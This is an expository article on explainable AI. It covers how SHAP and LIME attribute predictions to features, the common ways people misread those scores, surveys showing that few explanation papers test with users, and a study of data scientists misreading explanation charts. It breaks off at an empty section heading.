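# Computing Explanations and Communicating Them: How People Understand and Trust Explainable AI Interfaces

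## From a model's output to a person's understanding

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. Banks use such models to estimate the risk of a default, and hospitals use them to estimate the likelihood of a disease. Training derives a model's rule from past cases, and the rule may be anything from a short weighted sum to a network of millions of numbers. Nobody can tell why such a network gave a particular output by reading its numbers, so researchers have written separate software that probes the trained model and computes an explanation for that output.

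That account is usually a list with one number per feature. A feature is a single input to the model, such as a person's age or the size of a flat. A feature attribution gives each feature a signed score for how far it pushed one prediction up or down, while a feature importance gives a size but no direction. For an image, a text or a curve, the software usually overlays the scores on the input as colours, in a heatmap (also known as a saliency map).

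Computing these scores is a mathematical problem with a large literature. Getting people to draw the right conclusions from them is a separate problem, and researchers seldom test whether people do. The two problems differ even for a model with only two features.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most widely used attribution method. For a single case, SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction and divides that difference among the features. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference as the payoff.

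For example, a model might price flats, in thousands of euros, from their size and whether a station is near. Its average prediction is 300, but it predicts 400 for one large flat near a station, so an explanation has to account for the difference of 100. The facts about this flat can be revealed one at a time. Someone who knows only its size should expect 340, the average prediction for flats of that size. Someone who knows only that a station is near should expect 320, and someone who knows both gets the model's prediction of 400.

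How much each fact adds depends on when it arrives. SHAP deals with this by going through every possible order and taking the mean.

| Order in which the facts arrive | Size adds | Station adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, then station | 340 − 300 = 40 | 400 − 340 = 60 | 100 |
| Station, then size | 400 − 320 = 80 | 320 − 300 = 20 | 100 |
| Mean of the two orders | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The SHAP scores are therefore +60 for size and +40 for the station. Adding them to the baseline gives the prediction: 300 + 60 + 40 = 400. Scores can also be negative. In a similar example from *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, a ban on cats lowers an apartment's predicted price by €50,000 and a nearby park raises it by €30,000.

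For any number of features the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the prediction one should expect on knowing only those. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features it is always one half, which gives the last row of the table. With twenty features there are over a million sets to go through, and in practice the software works from a sample.

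SHAP is appealing partly because Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only way to divide a prediction among features that meets three requirements at once: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets a score of zero, and a feature whose contribution grows in a revised model never gets a lower score. But this guarantee holds only after someone has chosen $v$, and there is more than one way to choose it. The main criticism in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) is that different Shapley methods give different scores for the same model, despite the claims of uniqueness.

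A model cannot run with a blank in its input, so "knowing only the size" requires some stand-in for the station. The numbers above come from averaging over real flats of that size. Another option is to keep the size and draw the station value at random from the whole dataset. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example where the choice matters a good deal. A model that recommends applicants to a moving company receives two features, being male and being a good lifter, but it accepts every man and ignores lifting. In the data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, averaging over similar applicants gives both features a score of 0.05, while drawing at random gives 0.10 to being male and zero to lifting. Both sets of scores are proper Shapley values, but they would give an auditor looking for sex discrimination quite different impressions.

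Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice between averaging over similar cases and random drawing as a catch-22. Averaging over similar cases can credit a feature that the model never uses. Random drawing feeds the model combinations that do not occur in reality, such as a 20-square-metre flat with five bedrooms, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

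### How LIME fits a line

LIME is a year older and rests on a different idea. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and reports its coefficients. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

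$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the original model, $z$ an altered copy and $D$ its distance from the case $x$. A cap on the number of features keeps the explanation short. For a text, the alterations consist of deleting words; for an image, of greying out patches.

LIME's best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation succeeded, but this was an easy case because the reader only had to notice that a word was irrelevant, and did not need to know what its score meant.

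People often read SHAP and LIME scores as if they were the same kind of quantity. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, distinguish them: a LIME coefficient is roughly a rate of change, while a SHAP score is a share of the prediction. Suppose a model adds 3 to its prediction for every square metre, and the average flat has 60 square metres. For a flat of 80, LIME gives 3 and SHAP gives 3 × (80 − 60) = 60. For a flat of exactly 60, LIME still gives 3, but SHAP gives zero because the flat is of average size, even though the model's prediction depends on size just as much as before.

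LIME has weaknesses too. Its coefficients do not add up to the prediction, so nobody can reconstruct the 400 from them. Someone also has to choose $\sigma$, which determines how close to the case counts as near. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the model curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line will describe it well.

### What the 60 does not mean

The flat's +60 for size is a mean of two values in the table, where size adds either 40 or 80 depending on what one already knows. It is easy to misread this as meaning that a smaller flat would cost 60 less, but not knowing the size of a flat is different from knowing that it is small. To get the model's price for the same flat with 20 square metres less, one has to change that input and run the model again.

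Even the sign of a feature's score can mislead people about how to change the feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, with data that follow a standard bell curve centered at zero. The average prediction is 0, and a person at $x=1$ gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's score is +2. That person might try to raise $x$ further to get a better result, but this would lower the prediction, which peaks at $x=1$.

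The scores also don't show how features work together. In the flat model, size alone adds 40 and the station alone adds 20, but together they add 100. SHAP would give the same scores for a model in which size always adds 60 and the station always adds 40. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers every method, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the output's difference from the average and that handles non-interacting features one by one. If the models can be as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who relies on such a method to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Even when a feature's score is zero, the output may still be sensitive to it. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that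 an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem sets a harsh standard because it requires a method to work for every model in a very broad class, and the problem goes away for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest deciding exactly what you want to know, then querying the model many times.

A second misreading is to treat the score as a causal effect in the world. The +40 for the station describes the model, so a city planner can't rely on it to predict how a new station would change prices. Shops and jobs cluster around stations, and if the model has no features for them, the station's score can include their effect on prices. SHAP's own documentation includes a warning about this by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*.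 They simulated customers of a subscription service so that they knew the true causes of renewal. The trained model predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made it slightly less likely. The pattern arose because heavy users who needed the product both reported more bugs and renewed more often. It is useful for forecasting next year's income, but it doesn't show that adding bugs would increase renewals.

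Finally, the 60 depends on the average used for comparison. Comparing the same flat only with other flats near a station gives an average prediction of 320, which leaves 80 to account for. Being near a station no longer distinguishes the flat, so it scores zero and size accounts for all 80, although neither the flat nor the model has changed. *Shapley Values* shows the same effect with a model that predicts a penguin's sex. One set of features stands out when the penguin is compared with all penguins in the data, but body weight becomes the main reason when it is compared with its own species.

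The number therefore means roughly that size accounts for 60 of the 100 by which this prediction exceeds the average for flats in this dataset, when averaged over the orders in which one might learn the facts about the flat. People usually see only a bar with "+60" next to it.

### The chain from model to decision

The route from a model to a person's decision can be treated as a chain. The model produces an output, a method computes an explanation of it, and an explanation interface (the charts, words and controls on the screen) displays the result. A person then understands it to some degree, and trusts and relies on the model accordingly. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the computation, which only yields evidence, from the explanation, which exists once somebody has given that evidence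 a meaning. Under this definition, the +60 is evidence but not yet an explanation.

An explanation can fail at any link, and *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) classifies these failures. One is that the model itself may be wrong. Suppose damp has ruined the flat, but the model has no feature for damp. The scores of 60 and 40 then accurately explain a bad estimate, and a reader may well understand them and still be misled.

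The computed explanation may be unfaithful. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Methods that rely on random samples can also give different scores for the same case on two runs, and LIME and SHAP can disagree even when each works as defined. Bove and colleagues want developers to check faithfulness before anything else, partly because they can do it without recruiting users. On their own, users can judge only plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems. Rizzo and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart, since a very convincing explanation can have little to do with the model.

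The designer of the display decides what to leave out. If the screen omits the baseline of 300, users cannot tell what the +60 is measured against. Showing hundreds of weights does not work either, because users cannot take them all in. The display may also show something other than what the user wants to know. When one group of researchers designed a diagnosis tool with doctors, many of the doctors said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than the prototype's feature scores.

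A reader's beliefs, habits and biases also affect how they understand an explanation. An estate agent may dismiss a good prediction because it conflicts with twenty years of experience, though the doubt is sometimes justified, since a surprising score can be the first sign of a fault in the model. People without such experience tend to find longer explanations more plausible, and they may settle on an opinion after the first thing they see. Even a poor explanation can raise trust in the system simply by being there, while seeing the system's weaknesses early can lower it.

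These faults interact, which makes them hard to diagnose. If a buyer ignores a good valuation, the cause might be an unstable method, a confusing chart, or a bad experience with another website. Measuring only the final decision will not show which one it was.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

There is no agreed definition of understanding, but two recent proposals both connect it to what a person can do. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguishes comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Both come in degrees. A buyer might grasp that size raised the estimate and still not know how to use that in a negotiation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) borrows a definition from Speith and colleagues, in which a person understands something if and only if they have one or more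 of the abilities that go with understanding it. This definition is practical because researchers can test abilities, for example by asking a person to predict what the model will do, describe its rule, or name a change that would alter the result. A person may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Many studies also ask people how well they think they understand, which is easy to do but doesn't measure these abilities.

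Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks, for instance, how much people agree that they would feel confident acting on the system's advice. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave sensibly once it is in use. This distinction is easy to miss in such questionnaires. For example, a surveyor may trust a pricing model in general but not believe its figure for a particular houseboat.

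Reliance is what a person does with the model's advice. In a typical study, participants make an estimate alone, then see the model's output and give a final answer. The researchers record how far the answer moved. A person's reliance on a model may not match their attitude towards it. For example, a clerk who is short of time may accept every recommendation from a model that he thinks is poor.

The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong. How often people follow the advice overall doesn't show whether their reliance is calibrated, so a higher rate is not necessarily better. Suppose a model is right in eight cases out of ten, and two people each follow it eight times. One may have rejected exactly the two errors, while the other may have followed both errors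 and rejected two correct recommendations. A study of reliance therefore has to include cases where the model is wrong and count them separately.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one of these measurements as a substitute for the others, because someone may trust a system more after seeing an explanation without having understood how the system works. The study measures understanding directly because most models of the process assume that understanding leads to appropriate reliance, though whether it does is an empirical question.

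### Testing explanations with and without people

The usual vocabulary for evaluation comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three kinds by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and researchers test whether the explanation helps them do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it and researchers can control its difficulty. Functionally-grounded, or automatic, evaluation involves no people, and the researcher instead picks a formal property as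 a stand-in for quality and computes it.

Researchers often measure an explanation's faithfulness. One method removes input features in order of the scores the explanation gives them and measures how quickly the prediction degrades. Another uses artificial data whose relevant features are known in advance and checks whether the explanation marks them. Baer and colleagues note that the two methods can give conflicting results for the same explanation, so even evaluation without human participants has no settled measure.

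Doshi-Velez and Kim thought automatic evaluation was most appropriate for types of model that had already been tested successfully with people, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They considered it an open problem to determine which computed properties predict success on real tasks. Until that is known, a high automatic score doesn't establish that an explanation will help people.

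Of the simplified tasks, forward simulation matters most for what follows. The participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, whether or not it is true. If the pricing model wrongly adds 50 to the price of every flat with an even house number, a participant who has understood the model will add 50 too. In a related task, counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and has to say what would need to change to produce a different one. For example, the participant might see the flat and its scores and have to say what would bring the price down to 350. The +60 and +40 don't determine the answer, for the reasons above, so we should expect people to find this task hard even with a faithful SHAP explanation.

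Forward simulation tests need to be designed so that participants can't predict the model's output without understanding the model. With SHAP, a participant who sees 300, +60 and +40 can add them up to get the output and learn nothing about the model. Prior knowledge can also produce correct predictions. Someone who knows the housing market will often guess close to the model's price without looking at the explanation, and anyone who can recognise a dog in a photograph can guess what an image classifier will output. Baer and colleagues ruled out prior knowledge by using meaningless artificial curves. Their participants practised on 20 curves with a heatmap, learning after each guess which of two classes the simulated AI had chosen, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Because random guessing gets half of those right, only accuracy well above half is a sign of understanding, and even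 then a partial one, since people may be able to predict what a model will do without being able to state its rule.

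## How rarely explanations are tested on people, and why

Several groups have counted what share of papers on explainable AI include any test on people. Their figures range from under 1% to over 25%, mostly because they counted different kinds of paper.

### Where the figure of 0.7% comes from

The largest and most pessimistic count comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Suh, Hurley and colleagues spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. Their first search collected papers with "XAI" in the title or abstract, or with a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, they had 18,254.

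They then ran a second search to find papers in which people might have taken part. It kept only papers that also had a word for people ("human", "user" or "end-user") just before a word for testing ("experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview"), which left 253. Three people scored each of these, and the team set aside 16 as off topic, such as philosophical arguments about explainability. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method with people in some form and 109 had not. Some of the 109 called their method explainable by design and said it therefore needed no test. Others compared the method's output with labels that people had written earlier, which doesn't show whether anyone would understand it.

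Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, but this calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human study, even though nobody on the team read them. The second search would miss an abstract that says "we ran a user study with forty nurses", because "study" is not among the testing words, although "user study" is the usual name for this kind of research. It would also miss "we evaluated the explanations with users", because the words are in the wrong order.

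Other reviews have found more user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), whose search terms did include "user study", counted 220 user-study papers by July 2022, well before Suh and colleagues did their search. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. If all 607 belonged to the pool of 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, nearly five times the published 0.7%. This comparison is rough, since the teams searched in different ways. The difference is still smaller than the tenfold error that Suh and colleagues considered, which they pointed out would bring the share to only 7%.

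The pool of 18,254 papers is also very mixed. A paper that predicts crop yields and mentions explainable AI in its abstract because of a single chart counts as much as one that proposes a new explanation method. Suh and colleagues concede that some scientists use explanations to discover how a natural system works and don't need to test them on lay readers, though they think such cases are a small minority. So 0.7% is best read as a minimum, since an unknown number of papers in the pool had no reason to run a study.

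### Counts of narrower pools

The share is higher among papers that are mainly about explanation. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found 617 relevant papers from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper's claims with twenty yes-or-no questions. By this classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study.

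The team checked the language model by answering 25 randomly drawn questions by hand, and agreed with it 88% of the time. That is only about one check for each of the twenty questions, so the model's accuracy on user studies in particular is unknown, and a 12% error rate is large relative to a share of 11%. The 11% is still useful as an order of magnitude. The same procedure gave about 20% for two neighbouring conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

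For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% computed some score, and 22% ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about one paper in twenty, involved experts in the field of application. The difference between 22% and 11% doesn't necessarily show a decline, because the twelve conferences included CVPR and ACL, where the share of papers with user studies still seems to be around a fifth.

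In medicine, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) maps 371 publications on models that analyze scans. Experts or other users assessed the explanations in 104 of them, another 74 combined several kinds of check, and 178 had no validation. Only 10 used numerical scores, which dominate at the machine-learning conferences. Many of the assessments by medical staff only checked whether the explanations were plausible. A smaller share of studies qualifies under a stricter definition. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, Mohamed and colleagues reviewed 69 cancer studies and found that 83% had left clinicians out and 87% lacked a rigorous assessment of the explanations.

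| Count | Papers in the pool | Share with some human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI in title or abstract | 0.7%, as a minimum |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explanation, three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, twelve AI conferences | 22% |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* | 371 on models that read cancer scans | 28%, or up to 48% with mixed checks |

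Only a minority of papers in every pool test explanations on people. These numbers support a share of roughly 10 to 20% among papers on explanation at AI conferences. Among all papers that mention the subject, a few percent is more plausible than 0.7%.

### What the existing studies are like

Some of the existing user studies were unlikely to produce a bad result for the method they tested. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not report the participants' occupations, or whether they knew the researchers and so had a reason to be kind. Many recruited college students to try tools meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists. Studies that did recruit experts sometimes had only two or three.

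The questions were often leading. Some studies asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. Participants could answer such questions without understanding the model.

Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers they examined are hard to reproduce, don't discuss their limitations and poorly reflect real users and settings. Most also don't compare explanations with a baseline or a placebo. A baseline group does the same task with the prediction alone, while a placebo group also sees something that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. In the flat example, one group of buyers would see the real bars for size and station (+60 and +40), and a second group would see the same chart with random numbers.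 If both groups say they understand the estimate equally well, their answers reflect only the presence of a chart.

The missing placebo matters because, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) complain, most studies only survey users on the difference between no explanation and the researchers' own, and they expect almost any explanation to do better than none. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that the field took up user studies quickly and without clear guidelines, so researchers reuse questionable procedures from earlier papers and get results that are hard to compare.

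Another reason for caution is that the researchers who run the studies often have an obvious interest in the result. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) collected 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications. In about half of the publications, the study was an add-on to evaluate a technical innovation.

### Cost and credit

Studies with people are slower and more expensive than computation. Moshkovitz and colleagues give this as a reason why machine-learning researchers avoid such studies, though they call their evidence anecdotal. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a group that tested explanation methods on realistic tasks reports that its user studies were time-consuming. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations for the same prediction, more than any laboratory could show to people.

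But cost can't be the whole reason. Researchers can recruit lay participants online on demand, so cost explains the shortage of studies with doctors or pilots much better than the shortage of simple ones. Suh and colleagues add that the standard datasets for measuring a model's accuracy also took a long time to assemble. Researchers accepted that work, presumably because good results on those datasets make a publishable paper.

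*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) blames a publishing culture that discourages large studies of existing methods, especially studies in which the method fails, because such papers propose nothing new. The finding that 77% of papers present a new method fits this account, but it covers only published papers, not those that reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in itself.

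### Two research communities

The researchers who know how to test an interface mostly work in human-computer interaction, the branch of computer science that studies how people use systems, and its conferences are separate from those for machine learning. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on explanation interfaces, traces this split to a 2017 programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the American military research agency. The programme divided the work into generating an explanation and presenting it, and AI researchers mostly took up the first task. By this account, research on human-computer interaction turned to explainable AI only recently, and presentation "is often left as a secondary aspect" of design.

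The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, but they did not count them there. Suh and colleagues list as an open question whether papers with human studies cluster at such venues. Nobody seems to have measured how much of what one community learns reaches the other.

### Scores in place of readers

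Researchers who skip the user study usually do some other kind of evaluation. More than half of the 617 papers claimed to test faithfulness. In the older sample from Nauta and colleagues, the share of papers with computed scores, which need no participants, grew slightly after 2016, while the share with user studies stayed at about 20%.

Nauta and colleagues collect good arguments for preferring automatic scores. People like explanations that are simple and match their expectations, so they may rate a method poorly for accurately describing a strange model. They also tend to confuse the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. If a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them, an accurate heatmap marks the snow, and a viewer may well think the heatmap is wrong. People can also trust a heatmap that reveals little about the model. Adebayo and colleagues showed that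 some heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the model. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the dog. Critics also object that online platforms pay their workers badly and that results from user studies rarely replicate.

These are reasons not to let people judge faithfulness by what looks right, but researchers still need to test separately whether readers understand a faithful explanation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) observe in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that most of the scores were developed with little consideration of the end user. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a middle way, in which researchers would pick a task, such as finding a model's errors, measure once whether a given score predicts how well people do at it, and then use the score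 instead of testing people, for that task only.

### Explanations without a stated use

An explanation method is hard to test when it has no specific purpose. If a paper describes its method only as making a model "interpretable", a researcher running a user study would have to invent the user, the task and the measure of success. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that modern methods describe how a model turns inputs into outputs, but are designed with little thought about how anyone will use the description. The language model classified only 11% of the 617 papers as formally defining explanation or interpretability.

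About 76% of the papers in the same survey claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or finding spurious correlations. But a developer can demonstrate these benefits without testing the explanations on anyone else.

### Developers who design for themselves

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) centred their criticism on this in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. The title comes from a book by Alan Cooper, who held that software is often awkward because programmers design it for people like themselves. Miller and colleagues thought AI researchers were doing the same with explanations, and that experts on a model are poor judges of what makes a good explanation of it for others.

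Decades of research on how people explain things to one another have found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Someone who asks why a flat costs 400 may be comparing it with the neighbour's at 350, while SHAP compares it with the dataset's average of 300. People also expect one or two causes that matter to them, and seldom want a complete list. Most explanation methods take no account of either finding.

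Miller and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence from the literature was thin. They scanned 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop and judged 17 to be on topic. Five of these drew on social science in some way, and only one built its method on it. Of the 14 papers to which the question of human testing applied, 4 included an experiment on people. Suh and colleagues later wrongly summarised this scan as having found no empirical testing at all. Miller and colleagues' warning has changed little even among researchers who know of it. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited it, and only 6 of those tested their method on people.

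A much larger experiment gives an example of people designing for themselves. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 194 graduate students a model that rates diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Most of the students had already worked or interned as data scientists or software engineers. In a task of about eight hours, they were asked to write web pages explaining the device to the nurses who would operate it and each result to the patient. A written policy required them to use plain language.

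Of the explanations for individual results, 98% were pictures of the eye with regions highlighted by a standard tool. Almost half had no explanation of what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed the diagnosis to a feature called "image_embedding_973", which is a position in the network's internal coding of the picture and means nothing even to an eye doctor. The researchers judged that about 88% of the solutions required expertise in machine learning. Grading the students on the policy made them follow more of its rules but did not make the pages easier for a patient to understand.

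The students had no access to doctors or patients, and their course had taught them the tools they used, so a company with designers on its staff might do better. No nurse or patient read the pages either, so the study evaluated the explanations without their intended readers. The researchers rated the pages themselves after interviewing medical staff and people with diabetes. The study is still credible evidence of what developers produce when left alone. Even the best pages contained more than the clinicians had asked for. The clinicians preferred roughly the result, what to do next and whom to call with questions, and the highlighted picture could be left out.

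### Charts that come with the software

The retina pages also show that a display can reach its audience without anyone having designed it. A library computes the scores and draws a chart, and the developer passes the chart on. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe the same thing happening when engineers hand over a model. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear rationale. The managers or clinicians want to know what would happen if they intervened, or whether the data are reliable, and the list doesn't show either. Paterakis and colleagues describe this from experience and give no data on how often it happens.

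In the second half of their work, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Nine had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results concern the other 34. Asked why they chose their method, 18 of the 34 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it, and 8 mentioned a user-friendly interface for end users.

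The respondents then picked the difficulties they had met from a list. The two most common, each picked by 15 people (44.1%), were not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation and an option that read "It was challenging to understand or explain the XAI results to end users". The second option combines two separate problems, failing to understand the scores and failing to explain them to users. Both options were picked more often than choosing a method (8 people) and finding the computing power or data (10 people), which are obstacles that a better algorithm or library could remove.

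Fifteen people checked whether their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, and 12 used a numerical score. Only 4 ran a user study. Eight did not check, and 5 of those assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

The sample is small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities, so we can't conclude much from it about banks or hospitals. Fifteen respondents said the method had helped them significantly, and 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part, and that practitioners sometimes like explanations they misread. But 21 of the 34 had other machine-learning people among their intended readers, and the explanations may have worked well enough for those colleagues but not for other readers.

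### How much testing is enough?

Researchers in human-computer interaction could fairly object that most of these complaints concern another field, since they do run user studies. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, found 97 core papers with human evaluations from about five years of work in both communities, and the 607 papers of Pičulin and colleagues are a substantial literature. This is a good answer to the claim that hardly anyone tests explanations on people, but it is less reassuring about the methods themselves. A study that appears at an interaction conference years after a method's release comes too late for developers who have already built the method into their products.

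Another objection is that much current research isn't meant for end users. Work on a model's internals, often called mechanistic interpretability, tries to find out how a network computes its outputs, and its readers are other researchers. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. They classed 19% of the 617 papers as mechanistic interpretability and 31% as concerned with the concepts that a network represents. Excluding the first group, and assuming that none of it included a user study, raises the share of papers with user studies from 11% to about 13%. Excluding both groups, on the same assumption and with no overlap between them, raises it to about 21%, so the exemption is reasonable but doesn't explain the whole shortage.

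One argument for delaying tests is that deep learning advanced for years through methods that worked before anyone had a theory of why, so perhaps explainable AI should also produce many methods first and sort them out later. Testing a rough prototype too early can also lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning always had a clear measure of progress, such as whether a new network classified more images correctly. Explanation methods have no such measure, so producing many more of them may only add to the confusion. This seems right, and it also supports user studies in particular, because one of the few available signs of progress is whether an explanation helps people do something better.

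Miller and colleagues said explicitly that they were not asking for a user study in every paper, and they accepted computational evaluation for methods at an early stage. Suh and colleagues compare releasing an untested explanation method to selling a drug without clinical trials, but drug companies also screen many compounds for each one they give to patients. By that standard, a share of 10 or 20% might be adequate, provided that the methods in wide use are among those tested, and tested well. LIME and SHAP are too old to count as early work, and feature attribution, the kind of explanation they produce, was the most common in the survey, used by 24 of the 34 respondents.

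## Data scientists who misread their own tools

The first person to see a SHAP chart is usually a data scientist, who has to find a model's faults before anyone else depends on it. Data scientists have statistical training and often chose the software themselves, but Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found in *Interpreting Interpretability* that many of them misread its output.

### Eleven people and six planted problems

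The researchers first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work. They then built six of the problems into an exercise using US census records from 1994, where a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven people from a large technology company did the exercise. Each got the data, a trained model, a set of charts, a printed tutorial on reading the charts, and ten questions.

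Five of the eleven used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which makes its prediction by adding up one curve per feature:

$$\text{score}(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Each curve can be nonlinear but depends on only one feature, so a plot of it shows exactly what the model does with that feature. A GAM therefore needs no separate explanation method.

| Planted problem | What there was to notice | Found by |
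|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38 stands in for missing ages | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." mean the same | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours come in bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A model of 1994 may not work today | 10 of 11 |
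| Too few cases | Twenty wrong predictions can't show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 problems each (the counts above give 2.6). The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer to the relevant question counted as finding the problem. The last two problems also hardly required a chart. For the outdated data, the researchers asked whether a model from 1994 would work well now. Without those two problems, the eleven participants found eleven of a possible 44, an average of one each. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

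### The people aged 38

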